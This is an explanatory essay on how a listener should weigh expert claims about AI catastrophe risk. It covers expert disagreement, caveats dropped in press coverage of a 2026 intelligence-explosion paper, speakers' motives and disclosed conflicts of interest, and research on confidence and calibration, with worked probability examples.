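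The 10% figures that recur in these sources don't all refer to the same event. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% was for AI wiping out humanity within a decade. IBTimes' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes Geoffrey Hinton as saying that 10% for the same event seems "not an unreasonable estimate", though he added that nobody knows how to estimate it. He may well have been reacting to Hubinger's figure, which was already in the news. The two surveys asked about something else. The median researcher's 10% had no ten-year deadline and included outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future, and the MIT study counted $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe.

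### What does it mean when experts disagree?

Some people take disagreement among experts as a sign that the alarm is unfounded, because they think a real danger would have convinced everyone by now. Others take it as a sign that nobody can vouch for safety. Both groups can point to Hinton and Yann LeCun, who reach opposite conclusions about the same technology.

The first view requires a high likelihood ratio, meaning that disagreement is much more likely if AI is safe than if it is dangerous. This is plausible for an old and well-studied hazard. If a common food additive killed people, doctors would have noticed, so lasting disagreement about it would be mildly reassuring. But experts would probably disagree about a technology that doesn't exist yet whether or not it was going to be dangerous. The ratio is then close to 1, and the disagreement should barely change the listener's estimate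 of the danger. It is still evidence against claims that AI is obviously safe or obviously dangerous.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a dispute of this kind among experts over whether automating AI research will make progress accelerate or level off. The two sides start from different assumptions about how AI research works, so each can interpret new data to fit its own view, and CSET warns that better data may not settle the matter. An extreme acceleration may be hard to detect in advance or to rule out. If CSET is right, experts could keep disagreeing for years even if the danger is real, so waiting for them to agree would be a poor way to find out whether it is.

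The second view is easier to defend because it claims less. An assurance of safety is supposed to let other people rely on a system. If a third of the engineers who had studied a bridge thought it had a 10% chance of collapsing, we wouldn't need proof that they were right to close it. The AI Impacts figures suggest that the share of worried researchers is at least that large. A company can still show that its current chatbot is safe enough to use, but it can't truthfully say that the field has ruled out disaster from much more capable systems.

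The argument fails if a single dissenter is enough to cancel an assurance. At least one doctor opposes each vaccine, so under that rule no assurance about a vaccine would count. It matters how many experts dissent and whether they know the evidence. The argument also doesn't show that AI is dangerous, or that any particular restriction would help.

A listener who can't tell which of two experts is right can average their estimates, weighting each by how likely she thinks it is to be right. If one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 90% and the other at 1%, and she gives the first only a 1 in 10 chance of being right, she gets 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 1%, or about 10%. That is a considerable risk, even though she thinks the pessimist is probably wrong. The 1 in 10 is the weak point, because if she would give those odds to anyone who sounded frightening enough, any alarmist could raise her estimate.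 She needs some reason to think the pessimist knows the subject.

### Following a claim from a paper to the headlines

People often remember a claim without recalling where it came from. The psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss (1951) gave students articles on topics such as atomic submarines, attributing some to a trustworthy source, such as the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others to an untrustworthy one, such as the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. At first the trustworthy sources persuaded far more students. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, partly because students had come to agree more with the untrustworthy sources. In a follow-up study two years later, reminding students of the source brought the difference back, because they still remembered the source but no longer connected it with the claim.

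People who repeat a claim can drop its conditions as well as its source. In September 2026, 22 authors, including Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a paper on the possibility of AI systems taking over AI research and speeding it up enormously. The paper is public, so readers can compare it with the press reports.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) argues that such an explosion could compress years of progress into months or less. Its most quotable figure is that progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half, so that a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

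The figure depends on *r*, which measures whether extra research effort outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. The central estimates for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues averaged the underlying figures for their calculation and assumed that software efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months and that each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Nine doublings then take about 17 months.

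The period in this result starts only once AI systems do all the research. The result holds only if *r* stays at its estimated level and no other bottleneck appears, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments. According to a note at the end of the paper, the 90% ranges for *r* are wide, and in two of the three areas they extend below 1. Chan and colleagues call the evidence overall "mixed and in some cases indirect".

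GovAI left out some of this caution almost at once. Its summary of the paper still calls the evidence preliminary but doesn't mention that it is mixed, even though Chan works there.

The Axios article *“Window for action may close” if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026) reports the paper as saying that models that automate their own improvement "will create" an intelligence explosion, but the paper says "could". Olson corrects the impression further down by calling the explosion "far from certain" and listing most of the obstacles the paper discusses. Readers who stop after the first few paragraphs will get the stronger claim.

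Axios made the explosion sound more certain than the paper does, while Brazil's Exame made it sound closer in *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026). Exame keeps one condition on the tenfold figure, that nothing gets in the way, but leaves out that the year and a half begins after full automation, so a reader would reasonably think it begins now. Exame also describes the 22 authors as coming from companies such as Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The paper lists only four of them as affiliated with any of those companies, and most of the others work at universities or research institutes.

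A second claim sounds more certain when one word is dropped. Chan and colleagues write that "some tentative extrapolations" suggest AI will automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, keeps the word "tentative". 정 (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"*, drops it and says the researchers think AI could automate most such projects within two years.

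Other reports drew on earlier news coverage of the paper. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) credits Axios for the paper's caveats. MK.ru's *Крестные отцы ИИ предупредили о стремительном «интеллектуальном взрыве»* (2026) and HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* both relied on The Guardian. In MK.ru's version of the paper's closing sentence, the intelligence explosion became an "information explosion". Tribuna de Minas' *Mais de 20 especialistas em inteligência artificial* gives the number of experts as more than 20 in its headline and more than 100 in its search-engine description.

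A listener's confidence should fall a little with each retelling. In the earlier example, the researcher's warning had a ratio of 3 (90% to 30%). If each person who passes on his verdict has a 10% chance of reversing it, the ratio falls to about 2.4 after one retelling, 2.0 after two and 1.8 after three. Journalists rarely reverse a claim, but they are much more likely to drop an "if" or a "tentative", which makes the claim stronger. So a reader who has only the headline should believe a weaker version of it, and a reader with ten minutes can look up the paper and find the missing qualifications.

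She should also avoid counting each article as further support, because they all describe the same paper. Somebody who saw them all in one week might feel that experts all over the world were saying the same thing. Several of the articles repeat that AI systems now do 26% of Anthropic's research with only high-level supervision, a figure that comes from Anthropic alone. Pachocki's name is on both the paper and *Pacing the Frontier*, so anyone who adds up the names on the two counts him twice.

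## What does a speaker's motive show?

Pachocki is also the chief scientist of a company that sells the technology he was warning about. His motive may lead one reader to take the warning as an admission that was hard to make, and another to take it as advertising.

### The motives people allege

The best-known charge against AI developers is that they exaggerate the danger to get laws that suit them. The investor Marc Andreessen made it in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), comparing the AI debate to Prohibition. Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they thought it was evil, and bootleggers wanted the ban because they could profit from illegal sales. Andreessen thinks the bootleggers in the AI debate are chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic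 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it.

Other critics say the warnings are publicity, because a product that sounds dangerous also sounds powerful. Some said this about Anthropic's warnings over its model Claude Mythos Preview. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says people think governments are using AI* describes a private event at which an AI "guru" predicted that superintelligence would erase as much as half of the global workforce within ten years. The senior managers in the audience applauded, hearing a sales pitch in what their employees would have taken as a warning.

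Others make the opposite charge, that companies and investors play down the danger to keep selling. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in a 2024 open letter that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". Jacob Coxon made a more specific accusation when he resigned from Anthropic. In his post, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* quotes at length, he says that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully to sound reasonable in the press but voice their fears in private. The charge that investors play down the danger also covers Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies.

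In his essay, Andreessen also accuses professional AI safety experts and risk researchers of being "paid to be doomers". A milder version of the charge is that someone whose grants depend on a danger will be slow to conclude that it is small. Academics who dismiss the danger can have a motive too. A professor who has argued for twenty years that neural networks are a dead end would lose standing if the networks turned out to be dangerously capable.

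All of these motives are plausible, but a speaker can have a motive without being biased by it. *Biased Advice* (Robertson, 2010) gives the example of surgeons in McAllen, Texas, who see patients with gallstone pain, which usually goes away on its own or with medication. A surgeon who operates earns about $700 more. Robertson points out that only evidence can settle whether the money changes what surgeons recommend. Even if it does, some patients need the operation.

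### Why one company can gain from alarm and from reassurance

In *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, Gioino (2026) reports that Anthropic's emphasis on safety has reassured corporate customers that its models are less risky than its competitors'. But she thinks it is bad marketing to the general public, because it implies that the whole industry is unsafe. Airlines learned this early, and by the 1930s they had unwritten rules against showing mountains, night flights or maintenance work in advertisements, since any of these might make people think of a crash.

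If Gioino is right that the warnings have turned people against AI, then companies' interest in public approval is a reason not to issue them, contrary to the critics who call them advertising. She cites a Gallup survey in which nearly half of adults under 30 said that AI does more harm than good. Amodei denies that warnings caused such attitudes and blames the industry's failure to deliver the benefits it promised. He has an obvious reason to prefer that explanation, though it may still be correct.

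A company's motive also depends on which part of the danger it is talking about. It gains from overstating what its system can do, because investors and customers pay for more capable systems, and from understating the chance that the system will cause harm, because customers and regulators want that chance to be low. Suppose a company announces that its new model can find security holes that human experts miss, and that its safeguards will stop criminals from using it to do so. Both claims serve the company's interests, but a listener who has learned only that AI companies "hype the danger" would discount the first and might accept the second without question.

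A chief executive who says that AI may one day threaten humanity loses few sales, but he may lose many if he says that his company's newest model leaks customers' data. So a company's long record of warning about the distant future is weak evidence that it would admit to a fault in a current product.

Sperber and colleagues say that people commonly rely on a general impression of whether someone is trustworthy, because adjusting trust to the topic, the audience and the circumstances takes effort. People form these impressions quickly. In one experiment they describe, participants who saw a face for a tenth of a second judged its trustworthiness much as others did with unlimited time. A listener who generally trusts an AI company will trust it too much when it has a motive to mislead, and one who generally distrusts it will doubt it too much when it has a motive to be accurate.

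### How much an interested claim should count

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model poses a certain danger, which is odds of 1 to 4. The developer likes publicity. It would warn of the danger with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.6 if it were not. Someone with nothing to gain would warn with probability 0.6 if the danger were real and 0.1 if it were not. The listener's odds after each warning would be:

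developer: (1/4) × (0.9/0.6) = 0.375, a probability of about 27%

disinterested speaker: (1/4) × (0.6/0.1) = 1.5, a probability of 60%

The disinterested speaker would fail to mention a real danger 40% of the time, far more often than the developer would. Her warning is still much stronger evidence of danger than the developer's, because she rarely gives a false one.

The developer's motive makes its warning weak evidence, but the warning still raises the probability that the claim is true. Even if the developer would give the warning whether or not it was true, a listener who started at 20% should stay at 20%. Many people mistakenly treat "they would say that anyway" as a reason to think the claim is probably false.

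On these figures, she should learn more from the developer's silence than from the disinterested speaker's. If the developer gives no warning, the ratio is 0.1/0.4 and her estimate falls from 20% to about 6%. If the disinterested speaker gives none, her estimate falls only to 10%. This assumes that the developer isn't keeping quiet for some other reason, such as its lawyers' advice.

A claim counts as evidence of the opposite only if the speaker is more likely to make it when it is false. For example, a company might like to publicise impressive but imaginary dangers, while its lawyers usually stop it from mentioning real ones for fear of lawsuits. If it would warn with probability 0.2 when a danger is real and 0.6 when it isn't, a listener who thought the danger 20% likely to be real should lower that estimate to about 8% after hearing a warning. An assurance can likewise be evidence of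 a flaw, since a company that suddenly denies one nobody had asked about may have just received a worrying report.

Fang, Hawkins and colleagues study the most useful case, in which speakers mislead by choosing which truths to tell. In their example, a researcher funded by a drug company truthfully says that some patients improved, but leaves out that most did not. A listener who knows who funds him can work this out, since he would surely have said "most patients" if he could. Likewise, a developer that would love to announce that its model had passed every safety test might announce that it had passed several. The listener should then think it more likely that the model failed some. She needs a specific reason like this, not just a general dislike of the company, before she treats a claim as evidence against what it suggests.

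### How people discount interested advice

Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths have worked out how an ideal listener would take a speaker's motives into account. They presented the approach in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication* (2024). A longer manuscript, *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice*, describes two experiments. The model assumes that a speaker who gives advice cares about a mixture of two pay-offs:

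λ × (listener's pay-off) + (1 − λ) × (speaker's pay-off)

λ (lambda) stands for the speaker's benevolence. It is 1 if she cares only about the listener and 0 if she cares only about herself.

Suppose a credit card would cost the listener $50 more than it is worth to him, and the speaker would get a $100 bonus if he signed up. For a fairly selfish speaker with λ = 0.2, the mixture is 0.2 × (−50) + 0.8 × 100 = 70, which is positive, so she recommends the card. For a kinder speaker with λ = 0.8, it is −20, so she doesn't. But if the bonus were $1,000, it would be 160, and even the kinder speaker would recommend the card. So the listener learns little from a stranger's recommendation when her bonus is large, because the bonus could have led her to recommend even a bad card.

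In the first experiment, 626 American adults read about someone who recommended a credit card, a house or a medicine. For the credit card, the speaker was a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, and received a bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. Participants trusted the recommendation less as the bonus grew, but the bonus mattered less when they thought the speaker was kinder. Their average answers closely matched the model's predictions, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.99. But a simple rule of thumb, which subtracts the speaker's reward from her benevolence, fitted the answers about equally well.

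The second experiment, with 555 people, distinguished between the two explanations. This time the speaker and the listener gained together, for instance by splitting the bonus equally. A larger bonus increased trust, as the model predicts, whereas the rule of thumb implies that it should still reduce trust. People can evidently do better than simply ignoring a speaker who is being paid.

The experiments made the task easier, though, because participants knew exactly what the speaker stood to gain. Those in the second experiment were also told why the interests coincided, and the analysis left out 83 people who still didn't understand. The public gets no such explanation of an AI company's interests. Individual answers were also much noisier than the averages.

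The second experiment does suggest a way to assess the common argument that AI executives must be telling the truth about extinction because they would die too. Executives share the public's interest in avoiding a catastrophe, but they would collect most of the profit from a successful model and bear only a small part of the harm from a failed one. Their interests therefore match the public's less closely than two people's interests match when they split a bonus. On job losses or market regulation, executives' interests may hardly match the public's at all.

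### Why disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosing a speaker's interests can make matters worse, although disclosure would seem to help listeners discount what the speaker says. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, describes the experiment in detail.

In each session, some students estimated how much money was in a jar of coins after seeing it for about ten seconds from three feet away. Others, the advisers, had examined the jar closely and gave each estimator a written suggestion. Estimators always earned more for accurate estimates. Some advisers did too, but others earned more when the estimate was too high. In half of the groups with this conflict of interest, a note in large type under the suggestion stated how the adviser was paid.

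The six jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers with no conflict suggested an average of $16.48, advisers with a hidden conflict $20.16 and advisers with a disclosed conflict $24.16. Students tended to underestimate the jars' value, so the hidden conflict brought the average suggestion about as close to the truth as honest advice did. The gap between what advisers suggested and what they privately believed is a better measure of bias. That gap was less than $1 without a conflict, $3.32 with a hidden one and more than $7 with a disclosed one. Cain and colleagues found that listeners generally discounted biased advice too little, even when they knew about the conflict.

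*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011) further examines two suggested reasons why disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers may exaggerate more because they expect the listener to discount what they say. They may also feel entitled to exaggerate because the listener has been warned.

Listeners find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it. Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the population of the United States, after suggesting a figure that was 50% too high or 50% too low. They warned some students that the figure came from someone trying to make them answer too high or too low. The suggested figures strongly affected the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference. So someone who hears that AI will eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs may keep that figure in mind even after learning that the speaker sells AI.

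In several later experiments, disclosing a conflict of interest reduced bias, because listeners saw how good the earlier advice had been or could punish advisers for bad advice. Cain and Banker (2020), who review these experiments in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that they made dishonesty unrealistically obvious. Advisers knew that the true value lay in a narrow range, so any figure outside it was plainly a lie. Cain helped run the original study and has a reason to defend it, but the objection seems right for AI, because listeners rarely learn afterwards whether a developer was correct to say that a model was safe enough to release.

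The objection also matters because most biased advice is probably sincere. Less than a month before the energy company Enron filed for bankruptcy in 2001, 11 of the 16 stock analysts who followed it were still telling people to buy its shares. Many of their employers wanted Enron's business, but Cain and Banker think many of these analysts plausibly believed their own advice. An AI executive can likewise believe his own assurances because doubting them would be very inconvenient.

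Reputation and competition may help too. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a version of the coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can worsen a conflict of interest and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. AI companies do compete, but customers who can't tell whether last year's safety claims were accurate can't reward the company that made accurate ones.

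Robertson repeated and extended the 2005 experiment and found that disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest improved laypeople's decisions if they could also get advice from somebody unbiased. Conflicted advisers gave good advice most of the time, and disclosure could then hurt laypeople by leading them to discount advice they should have followed. Whether they had an unbiased adviser had the strongest influence on how well they did. Knowing that an AI executive owns shares in his company is therefore most useful to someone who can look for a second opinion. Robertson adds that laypeople seem to be poor judges of when they need one.

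### Statements against interest

Courts in the United States generally exclude hearsay, but they admit some statements that damaged the speaker's own interests, on the theory that people rarely say such things unless they believe them. The same reasoning applies outside court.

After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He presumably meant a plan for keeping far more capable systems under control. Few employees would say this publicly about their employer. Suppose someone in his position would say it with probability 0.1 if the company had no plan, and 0.005 if it had one. The statement is then 20 times as likely if there is no plan, so a listener who had thought the two possibilities equally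 likely should now be about 95% sure that there is no plan.

Hubinger's reply is stronger evidence about Anthropic than about whether AI is likely to kill everyone. His admission about the company went against his interests. His interests are mixed on the danger of AI, because he researches it for a living and Anthropic's leaders have talked about it for years, so a warning from him is fairly ordinary.

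Speakers can also use small admissions to gain credibility. Cain cites research in which managers who disclosed bad news about future earnings seemed more credible afterwards, at least for a while. Amodei has written that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including Anthropic, is that they haven't delivered on their big promises to benefit the world. He may well be sincere, but he told listeners nothing new, because anyone can see that AI has not cured cancer. An admission is stronger evidence of honesty when listeners would not have found out otherwise.

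Even honest people sometimes have a reason to speak against their apparent interest. In a model by the economists Chung and Harbaugh, listeners don't know whether an expert is biased, so unbiased experts recommend the opposite of what a biased one would, to be more persuasive. A researcher at an AI company who thinks a model is safe might dwell on its dangers so that people don't assume she is just speaking for the company. Her warning would then overstate her concern, even though it seems to go against her employer's interest.

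### What two people gave up

Actions can support a statement better than more words can. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2009) argues in *The Evolution of Costly Displays, Cooperation and Religion* that people learning from others look for acts that a speaker would be unlikely to perform if he didn't believe what he was saying. A man who says that a mushroom is safe and then eats it is more convincing than one who only says so. The act has to be worse for a liar than for a believer. Eating the mushroom does the man no harm if he is right that it is safe.

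Coxon's resignation fits this description. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees have to stay for six before they can keep their shares. He left without any. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone by the end of the decade should care less about shares than someone who expects to retire on them, so leaving would have been a greater sacrifice for someone only pretending to be afraid. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked at their companies for years, and had presumably kept their shares.

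The sacrifice is limited evidence. Mills gives no value for the shares, and although Coxon said he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", he still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. A warning that hurt Anthropic alone might help OpenAI, but his post accused both companies of acting irresponsibly, and he wants the whole industry to slow down, which would hardly benefit OpenAI's shareholders. He also gained attention, with more than 115 million views of the post by the next day. He could not have counted on that, and attention seems an odd reason to quit a well-paid job.

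Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He has said he expected to lose shares he had already earned, worth about 85% of his family's wealth. After journalists reported on the agreements, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares, and he kept his. His refusal is still good evidence of sincerity, because he expected to lose the shares when he refused.

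The case also changes how much a listener should infer from other people's silence. Some former OpenAI employees had signed away the right to say anything alarming, so they would likely have stayed silent whether or not they were worried. Listeners who were reassured because most former employees raised no alarm didn't know this.

### Why sacrifice shows sincerity and not accuracy

Henrich discusses martyrs, whose deaths persuaded others to adopt their faith. Martyrs have died for religions that contradict each other, so they can't all have been right, however sincere they were.

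An example with numbers shows this limit. Suppose the listener who starts at 20% thinks a researcher in Coxon's position would come to believe in the danger with probability 0.6 if it were real and 0.3 if it were not, since fear can spread among colleagues even when it is mistaken. At first she also thinks there is a 50% chance that he is an attention-seeker who would have given the warning regardless. The probability of the warning is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 if the danger is real and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65 if it isn't. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.2, so her estimate rises to about 24%.

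Now she learns what he gave up, and becomes certain that he means it. The ratio rises to 0.6/0.3 = 2 and her estimate to 33%. If he had given up ten times as much, her estimate would still be 33%, because she was already certain of his sincerity. To raise it further, she would need a reason to think that people in his position seldom believe in dangers that aren't real.

The money Coxon gave up is mainly evidence about him rather than about AI. Press coverage tends to miss this distinction. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* says that each time someone gives up money to say that AI is frightening, the warning becomes a little harder to dismiss, which is true up to a point. NDTV also reports that he didn't want to make Anthropic more valuable if he no longer believed in what it was building. In the interview with Mills that NDTV cites for the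 story, he made the different point that he had nothing to gain from raising its value.

Sincerity matters more for some of Coxon's claims than for others. He says that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone. He worked with such people for three years, so if he is honest, he is a good witness to what they say, but his view on whether they are right is one more informed opinion. He is also a useful witness in Anthropic's favour, because he said two things that an embittered former employee would have been unlikely to say. He told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, and Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports that he found its safety efforts sincere.

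Companies can make sacrifices too. According to TechRadar, Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to let the military use its technology for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Although goodwill from other customers may have offset some of the loss, the refusal is good evidence that Anthropic meant what it said about those two uses, but it is no evidence that the company's models are safe.

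The fact that employees keep building AI is only weak evidence that they don't fear it, though people often ask why anyone who did would stay. Staying would show that their fears were fake only if nobody with such fears would stay. In the post quoted by Yeniçağ, Coxon says his colleagues at Anthropic understand the risks but expect others to act irresponsibly, so they think they had better get there first. He considers this reasoning arrogant, but someone who accepts it could be terrified and still come to work.

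### When a motive can explain anything

A determined sceptic can find a motive behind every statement in this debate. The sceptic can say that a company warns about its model to get publicity, or calls it safe to increase sales. A researcher who stays at the company can be accused of protecting his salary, one who leaves after his shares vest of having already made his money, and one who leaves before then of wanting fame.

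Each of these explanations may be right in a particular case, but they can't all be right about the same speaker. Suppose a listener dismisses a company's warning because she thinks it had a 0.9 probability of warning whatever the facts. The probability of an assurance is then at most 0.1. If the company later gives one, she can't say she expected that too. By her own account, the company was acting against its interest, so she should take the assurance more seriously than usual. She could instead suppose that the company warns half the time and reassures half the time regardless of the facts, but then its motive explains neither statement better than a coin toss would.

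A listener can decide in advance what a speaker's motive predicts. Before a company publishes its safety report, she might write down that she expects the company to stress how powerful the model is and to describe the safeguards as adequate. If it does, she has learned little. If it reports that the safeguards failed in a third of the tests, she has learned a lot, and she can't dismiss the result as publicity because it isn't what she predicted. Without a prediction like this, a listener who starts out giving a claim a 20% chance of being true will stay at 20% whatever anybody tells her, even if the speaker has found a real flaw and can prove it.

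## When does confidence mislead the listener?

A listener who can't tell what a speaker knows or wants can still notice how sure the speaker sounds. People often take confidence as a sign of knowledge, a habit that psychologists call the confidence heuristic. It works reasonably well when listeners later find out who was right, but with forecasts of an AI catastrophe they may never find out.

### Why confidence is often a good sign

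People who know something are usually surer of it than people who are guessing. Wixted and Wells (2017) conclude that when police test an eyewitness's memory properly, a first identification made with high confidence is surprisingly accurate, while one made with low confidence is prone to error.

Forecasters' confidence can also roughly match their accuracy. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people made about world events over three years. The forecasters were overconfident by only about 3%, though more so when they were surest. They had repeatedly answered questions with clear outcomes in a contest that rewarded accuracy. Moore and colleagues contrast them with the political experts in Philip Tetlock's earlier study, who lacked prompt, clear feedback and were persistently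 overconfident. Extra information doesn't always help. In a 1965 experiment they cite, psychologists who learned more about a patient's life became more confident in their diagnoses without becoming correspondingly more accurate.

In *Confidence as an expression of commitment* (2017), Vullioud, Clément and colleagues argue that a speaker's confidence can also give listeners a reason to believe her, because she stakes more of her reputation on being right when she sounds sure.

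Suppose a speaker gains 1 point of influence each time she sounds sure, but loses 5 if listeners catch her in a confident error. If listeners catch every error, a speaker who is wrong 10% of the time can expect to lose 0.5 points by sounding sure, so she still comes out ahead. A speaker who is wrong half the time can expect to lose 2.5 points, so he does better to hedge. Listeners can then use confidence to tell the two apart. But if listeners catch only one error in ten, the expected losses fall to 0.05 and 0.25 points. Both speakers then do best to sound sure, and listeners can no longer tell them apart this way.

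Even the threat of getting caught may not do much to stop speakers from overstating their confidence. *Strategically Overconfident (To a Fault)* (Van Zant, 2021) found, in four experiments and a survey of professional advisers, that advisers deliberately expressed more confidence than they felt when they stood to gain from being judged competent. They remained more overconfident than people deciding in private, even after the people they advised had punished them for it.

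### How to score a confident speaker

A speaker is well calibrated if the things she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Suppose two speakers each make the same ten forecasts, and seven come true. One said 95% every time and the other said 70%. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, compares each stated probability with what happened, counting an event as 1 if it occurred and 0 if it didn't:

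Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. The two speakers get:

95% speaker: (7 × 0.05² + 3 × 0.95²) / 10 = 0.2725

70% speaker: (7 × 0.30² + 3 × 0.70²) / 10 = 0.21

The 95% speaker was closer on seven of the ten forecasts but still has the worse score, because squaring the errors gives large misses much more weight. Someone who said 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which is also better than the 95% speaker's score.

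A perfectly calibrated speaker can still leave out useful information. The 70% speaker gave no hint about which three forecasts would fail. A forecaster who gave 95% to the seven events that happened and 5% to the three that didn't would have scored 0.0025.

A listener can calculate these scores only once the outcomes are known. Until then, she can judge the speakers only by how confident they sound.

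### What people do before they know who was right

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, had students compare two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident one. According to a Wake Forest University press release, *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors*, there were 24 stocks, and two thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident adviser. Most also thought he knew more, although both advisers had been right on the same number of stocks.

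These students did see how the stocks performed, so ignorance of the results can't fully explain their choice. The two advisers favored the same outcome for each stock, but when one said 65% the other might say 80%. Both favored the correct outcome for 18 of the 24 stocks, so the more confident forecast was closer to the truth 18 times and further from it six times. A student who counted how often each adviser came closer, ignoring how far off the forecasts were, would have picked the overconfident one.

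### What happens when a confident speaker is caught

*Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports that confident witnesses lose their advantage in credibility when listeners catch them in an error. Jarrett (2007) describes the paper's two experiments in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. In one, 48 students read a court transcript about a theft on a campus. They found a witness who was absolutely sure more credible than one who admitted some doubt. But in half of the transcripts, the witness was wrong by an hour and a half about when the thief had left the room, and the students then found the sure witness less credible than the doubtful one.

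The second experiment, with 103 participants, is more relevant to disputes between experts. Two witnesses gave conflicting accounts of a car accident, and participants at first believed the confident one. They then learned that both witnesses had been mistaken about what they were doing earlier that day, and found the unconfident one more credible. The mistake was unrelated to the accident, but it showed that the confident witness could be sure of something false.

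*The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)* (MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney, 2008) reports two follow-up experiments in which participants believed witnesses whose confidence matched their accuracy. Neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom they believed. MacCoun and colleagues think people assume a speaker is well calibrated until they learn otherwise.

Vullioud and colleagues found the same reversal with advice. When two advisers said the same thing, people tended to follow the more confident one, but trusted the less confident one more once the advice proved bad. People also lost more trust in an adviser they had followed for his confidence than in one they had followed for his competence.

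Speakers can avoid being penalized for overconfidence by showing confidence without saying how sure they are. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019) had participants compare a confident person with a cautious one, then revealed how each had performed. When the confident person had stated his confidence and then performed badly, participants thought less of him than of the cautious person. When he had shown confidence only through his manner, they still preferred him despite his poor performance. He lost this advantage only if his manner clearly referred to a claim that could turn out false. Tenney and colleagues suggest that a confident manner is easy to disown because nobody can tell whether a loud voice meant 60% or 95% certainty.

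### When checking is impossible or expensive

After feedback, the witnesses lost their advantage but the stock pickers kept theirs. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, suspected this was because participants found the witnesses easier to check.

In the first study, 184 people guessed strangers' weights from photographs of the head and shoulders, with a chance of winning $100 if they did well. After each guess, they saw an estimate from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body, and they could then change their answer. The adviser was 95% sure on average for some participants and 30% sure for others. For the first five photographs, the adviser was either always right or always wrong, and participants learned the true weight after each one.

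With this free feedback, participants rated advisers sensibly. On a five-point credibility scale, the confident and accurate adviser got 4.00. The confident but inaccurate adviser got 2.23, less than the 2.84 for one who was inaccurate but modest. An adviser's confidence did not significantly affect how far participants moved their guesses towards the advice, but accuracy did. They moved 84% of the way towards an accurate adviser's figure and 54% of the way towards an inaccurate one's.

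The second study, with 377 people, varied the feedback. Some participants again learned for free how accurate the adviser had been, and their ratings followed much the same pattern. Those who never learned this moved their estimates 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's figure but only 60% of the way towards a modest one's, and they followed bad advice as readily as good.

A third group could buy feedback for one lottery ticket and earn at most two tickets per photograph. They moved 77% of the way towards confident advisers and 54% of the way towards modest ones, even though they didn't rate the confident ones as significantly more credible. They also checked confident advisers less, buying feedback an average of 0.63 times out of a possible five, compared with 1.58 times for modest advisers. Among those who bought feedback at least once, the adviser's confidence made no difference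 to how far they moved. Those who never bought it moved 83% of the way towards a confident adviser and 42% towards a modest one. The buyers had chosen to check, so they may have been more careful to begin with.

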